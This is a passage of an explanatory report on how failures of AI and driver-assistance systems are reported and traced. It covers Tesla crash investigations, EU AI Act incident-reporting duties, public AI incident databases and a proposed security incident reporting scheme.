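Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show how hard such a failure can be to trace. In Arizona and Florida, Teslas with driver assistance engaged stopped on freeways, and other vehicles hit them. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* notes that Electrek raised phantom braking as a possible cause. It adds that the drivers could have fallen asleep or become ill, in which case the system may have stopped the cars deliberately. The crash descriptions might show which explanation is right, but Tesla had them redacted.

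In April 2026, NHTSA ended its inquiry into Tesla's "actually smart summon", which lets owners move a parked car by phone. It cited Tesla's fixes and the low frequency and severity of the incidents. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency stressed that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Outsiders should check why an investigation was closed before counting the closure as a successful fix.

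### Corrective duties and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act applies when a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The article does not rank correction and withdrawal. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities what it has done.

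Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without this rule, a quick patch could destroy the record of which version failed.

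Neither article requires the provider to report exposure, or to show by a set date that the corrective action worked. But Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale, so an authority could ask for usage figures. The reports go to authorities, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them in a form that would let outsiders calculate a rate.

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 20, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 is in a different chapter and has an original start date of 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the same later dates.

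Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A company that supplies a chatbot's underlying model may therefore have to report a failure even when the chatbot itself isn't high-risk.

### Public collections of AI incidents

Anyone can search for earlier failures of the same kind in the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's incident monitor, which mainly cover failures that reached the news.

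The AI Incident Database has the clearest method of linking repeats. It groups news reports about one event into an incident and records similar events involving the same system as "variants". In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, about four per incident (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Variants help readers find recurrences but make them harder to count. If ten people suffer the same chatbot failure and editors file nine of the cases as variants, the incident count rises by only one.

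Krawczyk and colleagues list the fields that nearly every entry has: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the organisation that used the system, the people harmed and the system involved. The list doesn't include corrective action, exposure or software version. Optional fields can cover the technical cause, but contributors fill them in inconsistently. A reader who finds two failures of the same chatbot a year apart usually can't tell whether the company tried to fix the chatbot in between.

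AIAAIC collects controversies as well as incidents, so a recurring failure may appear as several entries or as part of one long dispute.

The OECD monitor is far larger, with more than 16,600 entries in July 2026, but that doesn't make it a better measure of recurrence. For example, it has an entry for the end of the phantom-braking investigation, so a count of entries on the subject would include the news that phantom braking had become rarer.

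The table compares what each system records.

| System | Corrective action | Exposure | Can outsiders check a claimed fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' regression tests | Only if the developer documents it | Number of test cases, not real use | Only with access to the tests and the model |
| Medical device effectiveness checks | Yes | Only if the manufacturer's plan includes it | No, but FDA inspectors can |
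| NHTSA's crash reports | No | No | Rarely, and not if the version is blacked out |
| NHTSA's recall reports and queries | Yes | Only if NHTSA requests it | Partly, because companies can ask to keep answers confidential |
| Reports under Articles 20 and 73 | Yes | Neither article requires it | No, but authorities can ask for more |
| Public incident collections | Only if a source mentions it | No | Rarely |

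### Proposals for better incident reports

The most detailed recent proposal is a security reporting scheme. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) drew it up in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* after asking 12 specialists what they would want from one. The European standards body ETSI chose it in late 2025 as the basis for a standard, and the researchers have continued to revise it.

Their scheme would fill two of the gaps. It calls for the exact model version and, where relevant, details such as the system prompt. It also separates an incident from the vulnerability behind it, and allows one vulnerability to have many incidents. If attackers used the same weakness in March and October, both incidents would link to one vulnerability, and a reader could see that the weakness had outlasted any fix made in between.

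The scheme also includes a question about which safeguards were in place and failed to prevent the incident. In a second report, the answer could include the corrective action taken after the first. But Bieringer and colleagues don't describe a question about what the company changed afterwards or how often people used the system. They count an incident as a security incident only if it involved an attacker, so an ordinary false refund promise would fall outside the scheme. The scheme doesn't yet cover AI agents either.

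In a trial, three of the researchers labelled the same five incidents. Their labels overlapped by 71 per cent on average, an encouraging result for such a small test. They disagreed more about whether an incident could also happen in other systems. Early reviewers complained that the scheme was bureaucratic and that it asked for information companies might not have or want to share. Reporters may therefore skip questions, and a company could omit the version number needed to trace a recurrence.

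For cars, the dispute is over what crash information companies may withhold. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* request an extension of the crash-reporting order, and Consumer Reports supports extending it for another three years. Consumer Reports also wants NHTSA to treat crash descriptions as confidential rarely, if ever. It suggests requiring any company that can monitor its cars remotely to find and report their crashes. That would reduce under-reporting, but no one could calculate crash rates without mileage data.

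Exposure is probably the hardest field to obtain because usage figures are commercially sensitive, but a rounded figure would often be enough. If a company reported no recurrences in "more than 30,000" relevant conversations, along with its definition of the failure and the version it tested, readers could apply the rule of three themselves. They would still have to trust that the company had looked for failures properly, unless an auditor could inspect a sample of the conversations.
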